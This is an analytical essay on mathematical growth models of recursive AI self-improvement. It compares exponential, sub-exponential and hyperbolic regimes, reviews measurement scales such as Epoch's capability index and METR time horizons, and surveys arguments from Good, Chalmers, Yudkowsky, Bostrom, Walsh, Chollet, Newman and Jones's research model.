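# Growth Models of Recursive Self-Improvement and the Length of the Sub-Exponential Phase

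## What does it mean for self-improvement to grow more slowly than exponentially?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help with the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then help to produce their own successors. A weak form of it is already routine. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, says that AI companies use their models to write code, analyse research papers and generate training data. Whether the process makes progress ever faster or gradually slows depends on how much each round adds to what came before.

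The whole cycle is called the self-improvement loop. A generation is one pass through the loop, from a system to the improved system that takes over its research work, and the generation time is how long that pass takes in calendar time. A generation can be a new model that takes months to train, or something much smaller, such as better tools around an existing model. Human researchers may do anywhere from none to nearly all of the work in the loop.

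Each generation multiplies capability by some factor. Suppose that all generations take equally long and that capability starts at 1. If the factor is always 2, capability runs 2, 4, 8, 16, which is exponential growth. If the factor keeps rising (2, 3, 4, 5), capability runs 2, 6, 24, 120 and eventually overtakes every exponential. If the factor falls toward 1 (2, 3/2, 4/3, 5/4), capability runs 2, 3, 4, 5. Each generation still improves on the one before by the same absolute amount, but the percentage gain shrinks toward zero, so growth is slower than exponential.

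Capability can grow without limit even if the growth factor falls toward one, as in the sequence 2, 3, 4, 5 and so on. But if the percentage gain halves each generation (100%, 50%, 25%, 12.5% and so on), capability levels off at a little under 4.8 times its starting level. If the factor falls but settles at, say, 1.1, growth becomes exponential again, only slower. This arithmetic assumes generations of equal length, and generations that get shorter can make up for shrinking factors.

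### The growth equation

Most models of the loop smooth these steps into a curve. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from the form that economists usually give it:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is capability, or software efficiency (how little computing a system needs to reach a given level of performance). The constant k sets the overall pace. The growth exponent p measures how strongly the present level of A affects the speed at which A improves. (Ord writes this exponent as r, a letter that other work on the subject uses for the returns to research.)

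At p = 1, doubling capability A doubles the speed of improvement, so the percentage growth rate doesn't change. At p = 0.8, doubling A makes improvement 1.74 times as fast, so the percentage growth rate falls by 13% (1.74 / 2 = 0.87). At p = 1.2, improvement becomes 2.3 times as fast and the percentage growth rate rises by 15%.

The solutions have quite different shapes:

- Below 1, A grows as a power of time, roughly t^(1/(1−p)). With p = 0 that is a straight line, with p = 0.5 a quadratic, with p = 0.8 a fifth power. A negative p gives growth slower than a straight line.
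- At exactly 1, A grows exponentially.
- Above 1, A follows a hyperbola, which rises without limit as it approaches a particular date. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity.

Economists describe the exponential case as a knife edge, because p has to be exactly 1. In practice, a value slightly below 1 can give almost the same result. Ord's table of growth rates includes p = 0.999, where A grows as the thousandth power of time. This is strictly sub-exponential, but nobody could tell it from an exponential over any period that matters. Ord also shows that growth can be faster than exponential but slower than hyperbolic. If dA/dt equals A times the logarithm of A, then A grows as a double exponential. Its percentage growth rate rises forever, but A is finite at every date. The power-law equation does not cover this kind of growth.

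The three regimes differ in how the doubling time changes as A grows. Integrating the equation shows that the time A takes to double is proportional to its starting level raised to the power 1 − p. Each doubling starts from twice the level of the previous one, so it takes 2^(1−p) times as long. That ratio is about 1.15 at p = 0.8, exactly 1 at p = 1, and about 0.87 at p = 1.2.

Take a loop whose first doubling lasts 6 months:

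| | p = 0.8 | p = 1 | p = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the second doubling | 6.9 months | 6 months | 5.2 months |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 20.9 months | 6 months | 1.7 months |
| Total time for 5 doublings (32-fold) | 40 months | 30 months | 23 months |
| Total time for 10 doublings (about a thousandfold) | 121 months | 60 months | 35 months |
| Total time for 20 doublings (about a millionfold) | 605 months | 120 months | 43 months |
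| Total time for all doublings, without end | no limit | no limit | 46 months |

The sub-exponential loop is still fast by everyday standards, multiplying capability a thousandfold in ten years. But its second thousandfold increase takes another forty years, whereas the loop with p = 1.2 completes its second in less than nine months. The three loops are hard to tell apart early on. Their second doublings take 6.9 months (sub-exponential), 6 months (exponential) and 5.2 months (p = 1.2), and a measurement of AI progress with ordinary error bars could easily miss a difference of that size.

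Ord is not sure that anyone working on these models believes capability will become infinite, as the last row implies. At p = 1.2, the formula leaves about three days for the thirtieth doubling, but training a new frontier model takes much longer. Some minimum generation time would therefore probably interrupt the curve well before the 46 months were up. Capability may also have a ceiling. Even the best possible algorithms can achieve only so much on a given kind of chip, training data on some skills may be missing, and the system that starts the process may have flaws that its successors inherit. A standard way to model a ceiling is to subtract a term that starts small and grows, as in dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, which looks like an exponential at first and then flattens out at the level K. A hyperbola can flatten in the same way. If the ceiling lies many orders of magnitude above the starting point,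 the hyperbolic model could still be accurate over a huge range of capability, though only for a short time.

The exponent p can also change over time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), by economists at METR (a Berkeley research non-profit that measures AI capabilities) and several universities, replaces the fixed exponent with an elasticity. This is the percentage by which the speed of improvement rises when A rises by 1%. For a pure power law, the elasticity equals p at every level of A. In a real research process, it can change as easy improvements run out or as AI systems take on new kinds of work. Self-improvement can therefore have a sub-exponential phase, in which the elasticity stays below 1 for some years before rising above it. The elasticity can also rise above 1 and then fall back below it.

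### The loop's own returns and observed progress

A plot of AI progress over time does not give the exponent p. The equation describes a loop with no outside input, but AI companies keep adding researchers, chips, data and money to every actual loop.

Growth economists first studied this problem in human research. In Charles Jones's 1995 model, new ideas become harder to find as knowledge accumulates, so a fixed number of researchers could not sustain even exponential growth in technology. Jones argues that technology has grown exponentially because the number of researchers has too.

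Modest growth in an outside input can hide a slowing self-improvement loop. Suppose again that p = 0.8, and that progress is also proportional to an outside input, such as the number of human researchers. If that input stays fixed, the growth rate drops by 13% each time A doubles. A 15% increase in the input cancels the drop. With capability doubling every 6 months, the input would have to grow by about 32% a year, and an observer would see steady exponential growth for as long as the input kept growing at that rate.

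Actual inputs have grown far faster than 32% a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at frontier AI companies grew two- to threefold a year over 2023–2025, that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and that the computing used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. By comparison, their calculations use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. With inputs rising this quickly, progress could be steadily exponential even if the self-improvement loop would slow down on its own.

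A sub-exponential phase is therefore usefully defined as a period in which the loop's growth rate of capability would fall if outside inputs stayed fixed. In self-sustaining acceleration, the growth rate would rise even with outside inputs fixed. Cunningham and colleagues classify loops the same way, with an elasticity below 1 giving sub-exponential growth, 1 giving exponential growth, and above 1 giving self-sustaining acceleration. They call the sub-exponential case "fizzling out", which is a bit misleading because power-law growth slows in percentage terms but never stops.

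Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates a world in which AI systems have already automated AI research, the computing available for experiments is constant, and research labour rises in proportion to software quality. Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends only on the returns to research. No company has run this experiment, so researchers have to infer p from data in which computing, research labour and software quality were all growing at once.

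A measured acceleration can also be misleading, because it might come from a surge of investment or a single new technique in a loop where p stays below 1.

### The shape depends on the scale

A further, less widely recognised difficulty is that "slower than exponential" describes how a numerical measure grows, and for most kinds of capability no one has established the right measure.

Ord's example is chess, where the Elo ratings of programs have risen roughly linearly. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, a player's strength, where the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. On the usual scale, 400 points correspond to a factor of ten in the odds. If a program gains 40 points every year, its Elo rating grows linearly, while its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by about 26% a year. Both descriptions are correct, and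 it is unclear which, if either, describes how fast chess programs are really improving.

The two best-known measures of general AI progress are related in nearly the same way.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. It combines scores on 41 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, into one scale, so that models years apart are comparable even if they never took the same test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the method. Every model has a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and the model's predicted score on the benchmark is

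score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A fitting procedure then looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores at once (1,324 of them, for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, in the original paper). Models earn a high value by doing well on benchmarks that other models find hard.

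The numbers have no natural zero or unit. *Frontier Lag* (2026) notes that the published index assigns 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5 and places all other models relative to these two, so it would be meaningless to say that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Because of the logistic function, adding a fixed amount to C multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by a fixed factor, just as adding Elo points multiplies the odds of winning.

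On this scale, progress looks like a straight line. The first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer, came out in September 2024. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models without this training.

METR's time horizon is a more concrete measure. METR's staff assemble software tasks, pay skilled professionals to do most of them, and record how long successful attempts take. They then run an AI system on the same tasks and fit a curve relating its chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which this chance is one half, which is about 4 minutes for GPT-4. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the horizon as a measure of task difficulty, based on tasks that are tidier than most real work and come mainly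 from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A 4-minute horizon does not mean that GPT-4 works for 4 minutes, or that it can do everything a person can do in that time.

On this scale, progress looks exponential. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. METR also tried fitting a straight line and a hyperbola to the data up to March 2025, and both fit much worse than an exponential.

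The straight line in ability and the exponential in time horizon largely describe the same progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) sets out in full the statistics that explain why. In a simple version of METR's model, the log-odds that a system completes a task of length t are a − b log₂(t), where a is the system's ability and b is the same for all systems. The horizon is the task length at which the chance of success is one half. This occurs when log₂(t) = a/b, so the horizon equals 2^(a/b). Because ability is in the exponent, the horizon must rise exponentially if ability rises in a straight line.

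The data agree reasonably well with this. Among models with both a capability score and a measured horizon, Ho and colleagues found that the horizon is approximately exp(3.69C − 4.58), where C is capability in the index's original units. The formula accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, which multiplies the horizon by 7.6 annually and doubles it about every four months.

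Equal steps on either scale do not necessarily represent equal amounts of anything. The spacing of ECI depends on the assumption that every benchmark has a logistic curve, and a different curve would space the models somewhat differently. For the time horizon, Nguyen and Fithian used METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to test the assumption that difficulty for AI systems rises evenly with the logarithm of human time, and found that it doesn't. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and rises almost evenly outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten. They do not dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially over time, but they question whether each doubling represents as much progress as another.

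Horizon measurements are also subject to ordinary error. METR (2026) reports that error bars have historically been about a factor of 2 in each direction, and that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer-use tasks than on software tasks. On its tracker, METR also warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The best systems reached that level in spring 2026.

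### What survives a change of scale

Some changes of scale don't affect whether the exponent is above or below 1. For example, reporting the square of A instead of A changes an exponent of 0.8 to 0.9 and an exponent of 1.2 to 1.1. Any other positive power of A also keeps the exponent on the same side of 1.

Whether growth is sub-exponential or super-exponential depends partly on the choice of units, because taking the logarithm of a measure can change the classification. When A grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly, so a loop that is exponential by the first measure is well inside the sub-exponential range by the second. Similarly, Ord's double exponential is super-exponential, but its logarithm is an ordinary exponential.

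A finite-time singularity, by contrast, remains a singularity on a logarithmic scale. Ord argues that if A passes every finite level before some date, its logarithm does too, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without bound also grows without bound. So if one researcher measures capability in Elo and another in odds, they would disagree about whether the loop is sub-exponential but would still agree about whether it is heading for a singularity.

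The agreement requires that whenever one measure grows without bound, the other does too, and many measures don't meet this condition. Ord's example is the average time between failures. Suppose a system fails on 10% of its tasks, and the failure rate falls by one percentage point every month. It completes 10 tasks per failure at the start, 20 after five months, 100 after nine months, and infinitely many after ten. The number of tasks per failure follows the growth equation exactly, with p = 2, and reaches a singularity. But the success rate has only risen linearly from 90% to 100%, and perfect reliability on a fixed set of tasks, though it may be useful, is not infinite intelligence.

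He thinks METR's time horizon is somewhat like this. A system with an infinite horizon could do the kinds of task in METR's collection with perfect reliability at any length. It could still be poor at learning from few examples or at original work, and another system could still be far more capable. A horizon that seems to be growing toward infinity is therefore weak evidence that the self-improvement loop is doing the same.

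Software efficiency is a better quantity than either index for judging whether the loop slows down, because it has a true zero and meaningful ratios. Cunningham and colleagues define it as the inverse of the training compute required to reach a given level of capability. In their example, the compute needed to match GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Software efficiency also feeds back into research, since software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips.

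Their calculation still uses a measure of capability, e raised to the power of ECI, which turns the index's linear trend into an exponential one. But the choice of scale does not affect the condition for acceleration in efficiency, which multiplies the response of capability to efficiency by the response of research effort to capability. If a different scale halves the first measured response, it doubles the second, so the product is unchanged.

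Efficiency is narrower than intelligence. Ord points out that a model in which only efficiency rises describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, while each AI worker stays as intelligent as before. He regards this as something like a lower bound, because the same labour could also go into making the systems more intelligent. But efficiency can also overstate the result, because he notes that even with unlimited computing, present methods might not perform well in fields where there is no clean way to score the output.

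## Why did early writers expect an explosion, and why did others expect shrinking gains?

The best-known argument for an intelligence explosion comes from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965), Good imagines a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

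Good's argument supports a sequence of ever better machines. If people built the first such machine, and it can design something better than people can, then it can design something better than itself, and so can its successor. But the sequence 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 also rises at every step, and it never reaches 2. To get an explosion, Good also needs a better designer to produce a design that is better by a comparable margin, which he takes for granted.

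### The proportionality thesis

The philosopher David Chalmers made this premise explicit in *The Singularity* (2010). He starts with the first system more intelligent than any human, and writes δ for the gap between that system and its creator. Each system creates a successor that is ahead of it by at least δ. Enough steps of this size lead to a system as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Chalmers considers the argument's most crucial assumption to be what he calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

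Chalmers allows δ to be either a difference or a ratio. With a ratio of 1.1, capability grows exponentially across generations and rises a hundredfold in 49 of them. With a fixed difference, capability could run 2, 3, 4, 5, which is sub-exponential growth but would still reach superintelligence eventually. So Chalmers could be right about superintelligence even if the loop never left its sub-exponential phase. His argument that the later steps would also be quick depends on a separate premise, that the systems would run on hardware much faster than brains.

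Chalmers points out that the thesis only needs to hold for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence, perhaps a hundred.

He thinks diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. In his example, a 10% increase in intelligence leads to a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Intelligence would then level off about 21% above its starting point.

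Chalmers doubts that returns would fall like this, because small differences in design ability seem to make a large difference to what people design. Turing helped to create the computer, while an average person creates nothing of comparable importance. This example is weaker than it looks because it compares designers who face the same problem at the same time. It is evidence about how much ability matters when difficulty is fixed, but the worry about diminishing returns is that difficulty rises as designs improve.

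He also argues that a designer stuck at a local optimum, where every small change makes the system worse, could jump to a very different design. And even if intelligence levelled off, a modest gain in intelligence together with a large gain in speed would have some of the effects of an explosion.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of exponentially shrinking increases reaches a limit. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers answered that his definitions exclude such a series, since every step must be at least δ. He is right, but the objection then applies to the premise that steps this large will continue. Chalmers says he has no conclusive argument on this point, and he was a little disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper had focused on the proportionality thesis.

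The same paper includes a parody that Chalmers heard from a teacher in Berkeley. In the parody, a superteacher is someone who surpasses all existing teachers at teaching. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. Nobody expects one. Chalmers thinks this is because a teacher who is 10% better probably can't make pupils 10% better at teaching, and the capacity of the brain would eventually limit the gains anyway. AI design may be different, but Good's reasoning alone can't establish that.

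### Returns on reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) treats recursive self-improvement as an investment problem. He asks how much an AI system gains when it puts its cognitive work into larger, faster or better-designed minds, and calls this gain the return on cognitive reinvestment.

Yudkowsky's illustration is the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to k further neutrons, and a chain reaction dies out if k is below 1. The reactor ran at k = 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes. Most of the neutrons came immediately from splitting atoms, but about 0.6% came later. If the immediate neutrons alone had given k = 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky uses the example to show how much can depend on a small change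 near a threshold, and says he does not intend it as an argument by analogy.

Taken literally, this picture leaves little room for a long sub-exponential phase. Suppose each gain in capability is k times the previous gain. A constant k below 1 gives a bounded total, k = 1 gives a straight line, and a constant k above 1 gives exponential growth. But k can also change over time. If capability runs 1, 4, 9, 16, the gains are 3, 5 and 7, so k starts at 1.67 and falls toward 1 without reaching it. Growth stays faster than linear and slower than exponential for as long as this pattern continues.

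Yudkowsky describes three positions, which he calls fizzle, combustion and explosion. The case for a fizzle is that most interesting computing problems require exponentially more work for each equal improvement, so a system that invests work w gets back log(w). If it reinvests that, it gets log(w + log(w)), and so on. With w = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the first two values are 6.908 and 6.915, and later values hardly change.

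The logarithm only partly explains this result. The calculation also adds the latest return to the original w instead of accumulating work over time. If the system keeps working and its past research counts, logarithmic returns give unlimited but extremely slow growth. Suppose ability is the logarithm of all research so far, and research accumulates at a rate equal to ability. Ability then reaches about 9 after a thousand units of time and about 17 after a million.

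In the combustion position, which Yudkowsky attributes roughly to the economist Robin Hanson, AI gradually speeds up an economy that remains far larger than any single AI system. Growth stays roughly exponential, at a higher rate.

His main evidence for an explosion is human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the one from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains apparently did not become exponentially harder to evolve. And humans, unlike an AI system, could never use their discoveries to enlarge or redesign their own brains.

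Yudkowsky admits that this version of the argument is greatly oversimplified. It is evidence only against the claim that difficulty rises exponentially, and a milder rise could still slow the loop. The argument is also based on evidence from natural selection, and problems that are hard for natural selection may be easy for an engineer, or the reverse. Finally, the evolutionary record is subject to a selection effect, because only a species whose evolution went well enough could study it.

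### Effort divided by difficulty

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) puts the question into a short equation, which Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, restates as

dI/dt = O/R

I is intelligence, O is optimization power (the effort that goes into improving the system), and R is recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve). An AI system that works on itself adds to O, so Benthall writes O = αI + β, where β is the effort of outside researchers. If R is constant, intelligence grows exponentially.

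If R falls as intelligence rises, growth is faster still. *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, an account of a critique by the philosopher David Thorstad, quotes Bostrom's reason for considering this case: historical trends suggest that intelligence has doubled every 18 months, which he says "entails recalcitrance declining as the inverse of system power". If effort is also proportional to I, the equation becomes dI/dt = kI², which gives hyperbolic growth with a growth exponent p of 2.

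But a steady doubling implies falling recalcitrance only if research effort stayed constant. If effort had also doubled every 18 months, the same record would imply constant recalcitrance, and if it had grown faster, recalcitrance must have risen. Bostrom's inference therefore has the same problem as any attempt to estimate p from a plot of past progress.

Thorstad disputes the doubling itself. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his argument cites Thompson and colleagues (2022), who found that exponential improvements in hardware brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. The number of transistors on the best circuits rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and Thorstad thinks it implausible that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He is probably right about that, but whether gains count as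 linear depends on the scale used to measure them, such as Elo ratings in chess.

Sebastian Benthall, an information scientist, keeps Bostrom's equation but assumes that recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence. When I is large, effort and recalcitrance then grow at the same rate, so dI/dt approaches a constant and intelligence grows linearly. He expects recalcitrance to rise because a system makes the easiest discoveries first and then has to search longer for the rest.

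This reason supports rising difficulty, but not the particular rate Benthall chose. If effort is proportional to I and recalcitrance rises as I^m, the growth exponent is p = 1 − m, so any positive m makes growth sub-exponential. Benthall's m = 1 makes growth linear, but m = 0.2 gives p = 0.8, which looks exponential for quite a while, and growth has no ceiling in either case.

Benthall's more detailed argument is that software changes alone must eventually stop helping. He treats prediction as an essential part of intelligence and lists four ways to improve it. A system can calculate more accurately, up to perfect accuracy, and faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It cannot improve its prior assumptions without evidence, and it can only get better data by interacting with the world. This is a good argument that a limit exists, but it doesn't show how far away the limit is. The 700-fold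 reduction in the compute needed to match GPT-2 suggests that the limit was still distant in 2019. Benthall concedes that his case is not decisive.

### Bounded gains and slowing gains

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the AI researcher Toby Walsh gives a simple model of self-improvement with a limit. If each generation improves by half as much as the previous one, the system can keep improving forever without exceeding double its original intelligence.

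The doubling comes from assuming that the first gain is half the starting level and each later gain is half the previous one, so that the total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on. If each gain were 99% of the previous one, the same first gain would lead to a ceiling of 51 times the starting level, high enough for most of what people mean by an intelligence explosion. Gains can also shrink toward zero without the total having a ceiling. For example, the sum of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on grows without limit.

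Walsh offers the factor of one half only as an example. He argues for the general pattern of shrinking gains, since most AI systems up to 2016 had improved easily at first and then with great difficulty. He cites Paul Allen and Mark Greaves's "complexity brake", the idea that deeper understanding of a natural system requires ever more specialised knowledge. He also thinks that ability at a task is quite different from the ability to get better at learning tasks. He writes that deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition, but people had made all the improvements to deep learning itself.

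That last observation is out of date, since AI companies now use their models in AI research. The distinction still matters, because a model can become much better at writing software but only a little better at finding new training methods. In 2016, Walsh expected AI to surpass people within 30 or 40 years, through hard human work and without runaway growth.

A simple model covers the range from a loop that stalls to one that explodes. Let S be all the research done so far, and let intelligence be I = S^r, where r is the returns to research (the number of times I doubles when S doubles). Research accumulates at a rate equal to intelligence, dS/dt = I. These equations give a growth exponent of p = 2 − 1/r.

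| Effect of doubling all research so far | Returns r | Course of intelligence over time | Growth exponent p |
|---|---|---|---|
| +26% | 1/3 | square root | −1 |
| +41% | 1/2 | straight line | 0 |
| +59% | 2/3 | quadratic | 0.5 |
| +87% | 0.9 | ninth power | 0.89 |
| +100% | 1 | exponential | 1 |
| +138% | 1.25 | hyperbola | 1.2 |

In every row with r below 1, intelligence grows at a falling percentage rate but without limit. This is true even at r = 1/3, where doubling all past research raises intelligence by only 26%. Bounded growth requires a stronger assumption, such as a finite stock of discoveries.

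Whether the r = 1 row is the case without diminishing returns, so that acceleration would require something quite unusual, depends on what each discovery adds. If every discovery takes the same effort and adds a fixed amount of intelligence, r is exactly 1. If every discovery takes the same effort but adds 10%, intelligence is an exponential function of research, and the loop has a p of 2. The second assumption is not far-fetched, since people often describe improvements to algorithms as percentage savings, but it's not obvious that the next 10% will take the same effort as the last.

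### Chollet's model of discovery

François Chollet, who later created the Keras software for deep learning, argues in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012) that science needs exponentially growing effort to make linear progress. He tries to derive this from a simulation of 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and a random required effort, both between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one after another with 100 points of effort each, and each takes the set of remaining discoveries with the greatest total impact within that limit. Averaged over 100 runs, the first researcher achieves an impact of 801, the second 310 and the third 246.

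Chollet calls this an exponential decline and applies it to an AI system that researches AI. Each discovery speeds up the next, but the impact of discoveries falls by a constant factor. The total impact approaches a fixed limit, as in Walsh's model, and the rate of progress falls exponentially toward zero. Exponentially growing computing resources could keep progress linear.

Chollet's own numbers don't fit an exponential decline, in which each researcher would achieve the same fraction of what the previous one did. The second researcher achieves 39% as much as the first, but the third achieves 79% as much as the second. The numbers are much closer to a square-root law, in which total impact grows as the square root of total effort. That law predicts that the second and third researchers achieve 41% and 32% as much as the first, and the simulation gave 39% and 31%. When the pool of discoveries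 is large, Chollet's assumptions imply a square-root law until about a third of the total effort has gone in. As the table above shows, a self-improving system with square-root returns grows linearly.

The pool of discoveries eventually runs out because Chollet made it finite. He recognises that an unlimited pool would change the result and that new paradigms open up new discoveries, but he assumes that the pool of paradigms is finite too. He chose the random distributions because he had no data, and he advises readers to treat the model as something from a random blog.

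By Chollet's figures, the number of scientists doubled about every 50 years from 1500 to 1900 and then grew about tenfold every 50 years, yet physics did not seem to advance more between 1940 and 1990 than between 1890 and 1940. The comparison of the two periods is an impression, not a measurement. Even if it is right, and each equal step in knowledge takes ten times the effort of the previous one, a self-improving loop could still grow exponentially, provided each step also made ten times as much research effort available.

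Better AI software can make it possible to run more AI researchers on the same chips, whereas a better theory in human science rarely produces more scientists. Yudkowsky similarly argued that humans never used their discoveries to build better brains. So although the history of science is good evidence that research gets harder, it is weak evidence about how quickly research effort would grow if AI systems did the research that improves AI.

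### Bottlenecks outside the system

In a 2017 essay, Chollet accepts that recursive self-improvement is real and gives civilisation as an example. But he thinks such systems improve linearly or along an S-curve because of bottlenecks, diminishing returns and counter-reactions. In the AI Podcast's *François Chollet* episode, he explains that speeding up one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes the 2017 essay and partly disputes it.

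MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), by Yudkowsky, mostly answers a different part of Chollet's essay, the claim that intelligence is specialised and depends on its surroundings. One of its examples is Go, where people built up their knowledge over many generations and AlphaGo Zero surpassed them after three days of playing against itself. This shows that a system can sometimes do without a large stock of human knowledge. The example is less useful as a model of the self-improvement loop, because Go has exact rules and a clear winner, and AlphaGo Zero improved its play without redesigning its own learning method. Yudkowsky himself says that the fast progress in Go did not involve the kind of self-improving AI he once had in mind.

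Steve Newman makes a broader case for bottlenecks in *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an essay from the time of GPT-4. His example is a manufacturer that puts its profits into research, becomes more efficient and earns more to reinvest. Real companies don't take over the world economy this way, because research often returns too little. Suppose a company spends $10 million a year on production and pays $5 million for a process that is 3% more efficient. It saves $300,000 a year, so it needs over 16 years to recover the cost.

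But a loop with a low return can still grow exponentially, if slowly. If the manufacturer could keep buying savings at that price and reinvest them all, the savings would grow by about 6% a year. They would level off because the company can't save more than it spends, or because each further improvement costs more. Newman argues separately that costs rise, citing the growing research effort behind each improvement in computer chips. He also expects shortages of computing power for experiments, and of training data once AI systems outgrow what people have written.

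He also argues more broadly that every feedback loop on Earth has eventually met a limit, because otherwise the planet would not exist in its present form. This makes an eventual limit very likely, but it could come after a small gain or an enormous one.

Newman leaves open whether superhuman AI researchers would outpace the rising difficulty of research. He suggests comparing the pace of AI progress with the growth of research spending. If progress continues only because spending grows exponentially, he would count that as evidence against a takeoff, since spending must eventually level off.

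## What decides whether the loop speeds up or slows down?

Newman's test compares the pace of AI progress with the growth of the effort behind it. Charles Jones's 1995 growth model turns that comparison into an equation, and much of the recent work on the self-improvement loop starts from it. In Ord's notation, it is

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, here software efficiency. L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive each of them is. The two exponents represent different reasons why more research brings less than proportionate progress.

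Researchers who work at the same time repeat some of each other's work and have to coordinate, which economists call "stepping on toes". The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for this effect. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress if λ = 1, but makes it only 1.41 times as fast if λ = 0.5. In that case, doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers.

The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, an effect called "fishing out". At β = 0, a given staff would produce the same percentage growth in A forever. At β = 0.6, the growth rate that the same staff can achieve falls by 34% each time A doubles.

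If the number of researchers never changes, L is constant and the model reduces to the growth equation with p = 1 − β. Jones takes β to be above zero, so p is below 1 and growth is sub-exponential. With β = 0.6 and a first doubling of 6 months, the second doubling takes 9 months and the tenth takes 21 years. Duplicated effort doesn't change this pattern, because λ only matters when the number of researchers changes.

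Jones's assumption fits the record of human research fairly well. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Nicholas Bloom and others on industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where a 1% improvement in technology speeds up further improvement by well under 1%. Steady growth in these industries has required more and more researchers.

### Replacing human labour with AI labour

Suppose that AI systems do all the research. If C is the computing power that a company devotes to it, the amount of research labour is

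L = C × A

because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. (This takes for granted that a gain in training efficiency makes a model equally cheaper to run, which need not be exactly true.) Substituting C × A for L gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With C fixed, the growth exponent is p = 1 + λ − β. Better software supplies more researchers, which adds λ to the exponent, but it also leaves harder ideas to find, which subtracts β.

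The returns to research, r, depend on the same two numbers, λ and β. If A and L both grow at steady rates in the original equation, the boost from extra researchers (λ times the growth rate of L) must exactly offset the drag from harder ideas (β times the growth rate of A). The growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of L is therefore λ/β. Under steady growth, cumulative research grows at the same rate as L, so λ/β is also the number of times A doubles when cumulative research doubles, which is r.

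Both p = 1 + λ − β and r = λ/β are above 1 when λ is larger than β and below 1 when λ is smaller. They are related exactly by p = 1 + λ(1 − 1/r). Setting λ = 1 gives p = 2 − 1/r, the formula from the simple model of accumulated research, which left out duplicated effort.

Two cases with λ = 0.5 show how the balance works:

| | β = 0.6 | β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth exponent p | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Returns to research r | 0.83 | 1.25 |
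| Increase in researchers needed to make the next doubling equally quick | 2.30-fold | 1.74-fold |
| Increase in researchers that a doubling of efficiency supplies | 2-fold | 2-fold |
| Tenth doubling, if the first takes 6 months | 11.2 months | 3.2 months |
| Total time for ten doublings | 84 months | 45 months |

The third and fourth rows show why the loop speeds up or slows down. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the research workforce. If the next doubling needs 2.30 times as many researchers, there are too few, and it takes 7% longer than the last one. If it needs only 1.74 times as many, there are more than enough, and it takes 7% less time. With a fixed human staff, growth would be sub-exponential in both cases, with p at 0.4 and 0.6.

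### Why the best-known model holds chips fixed

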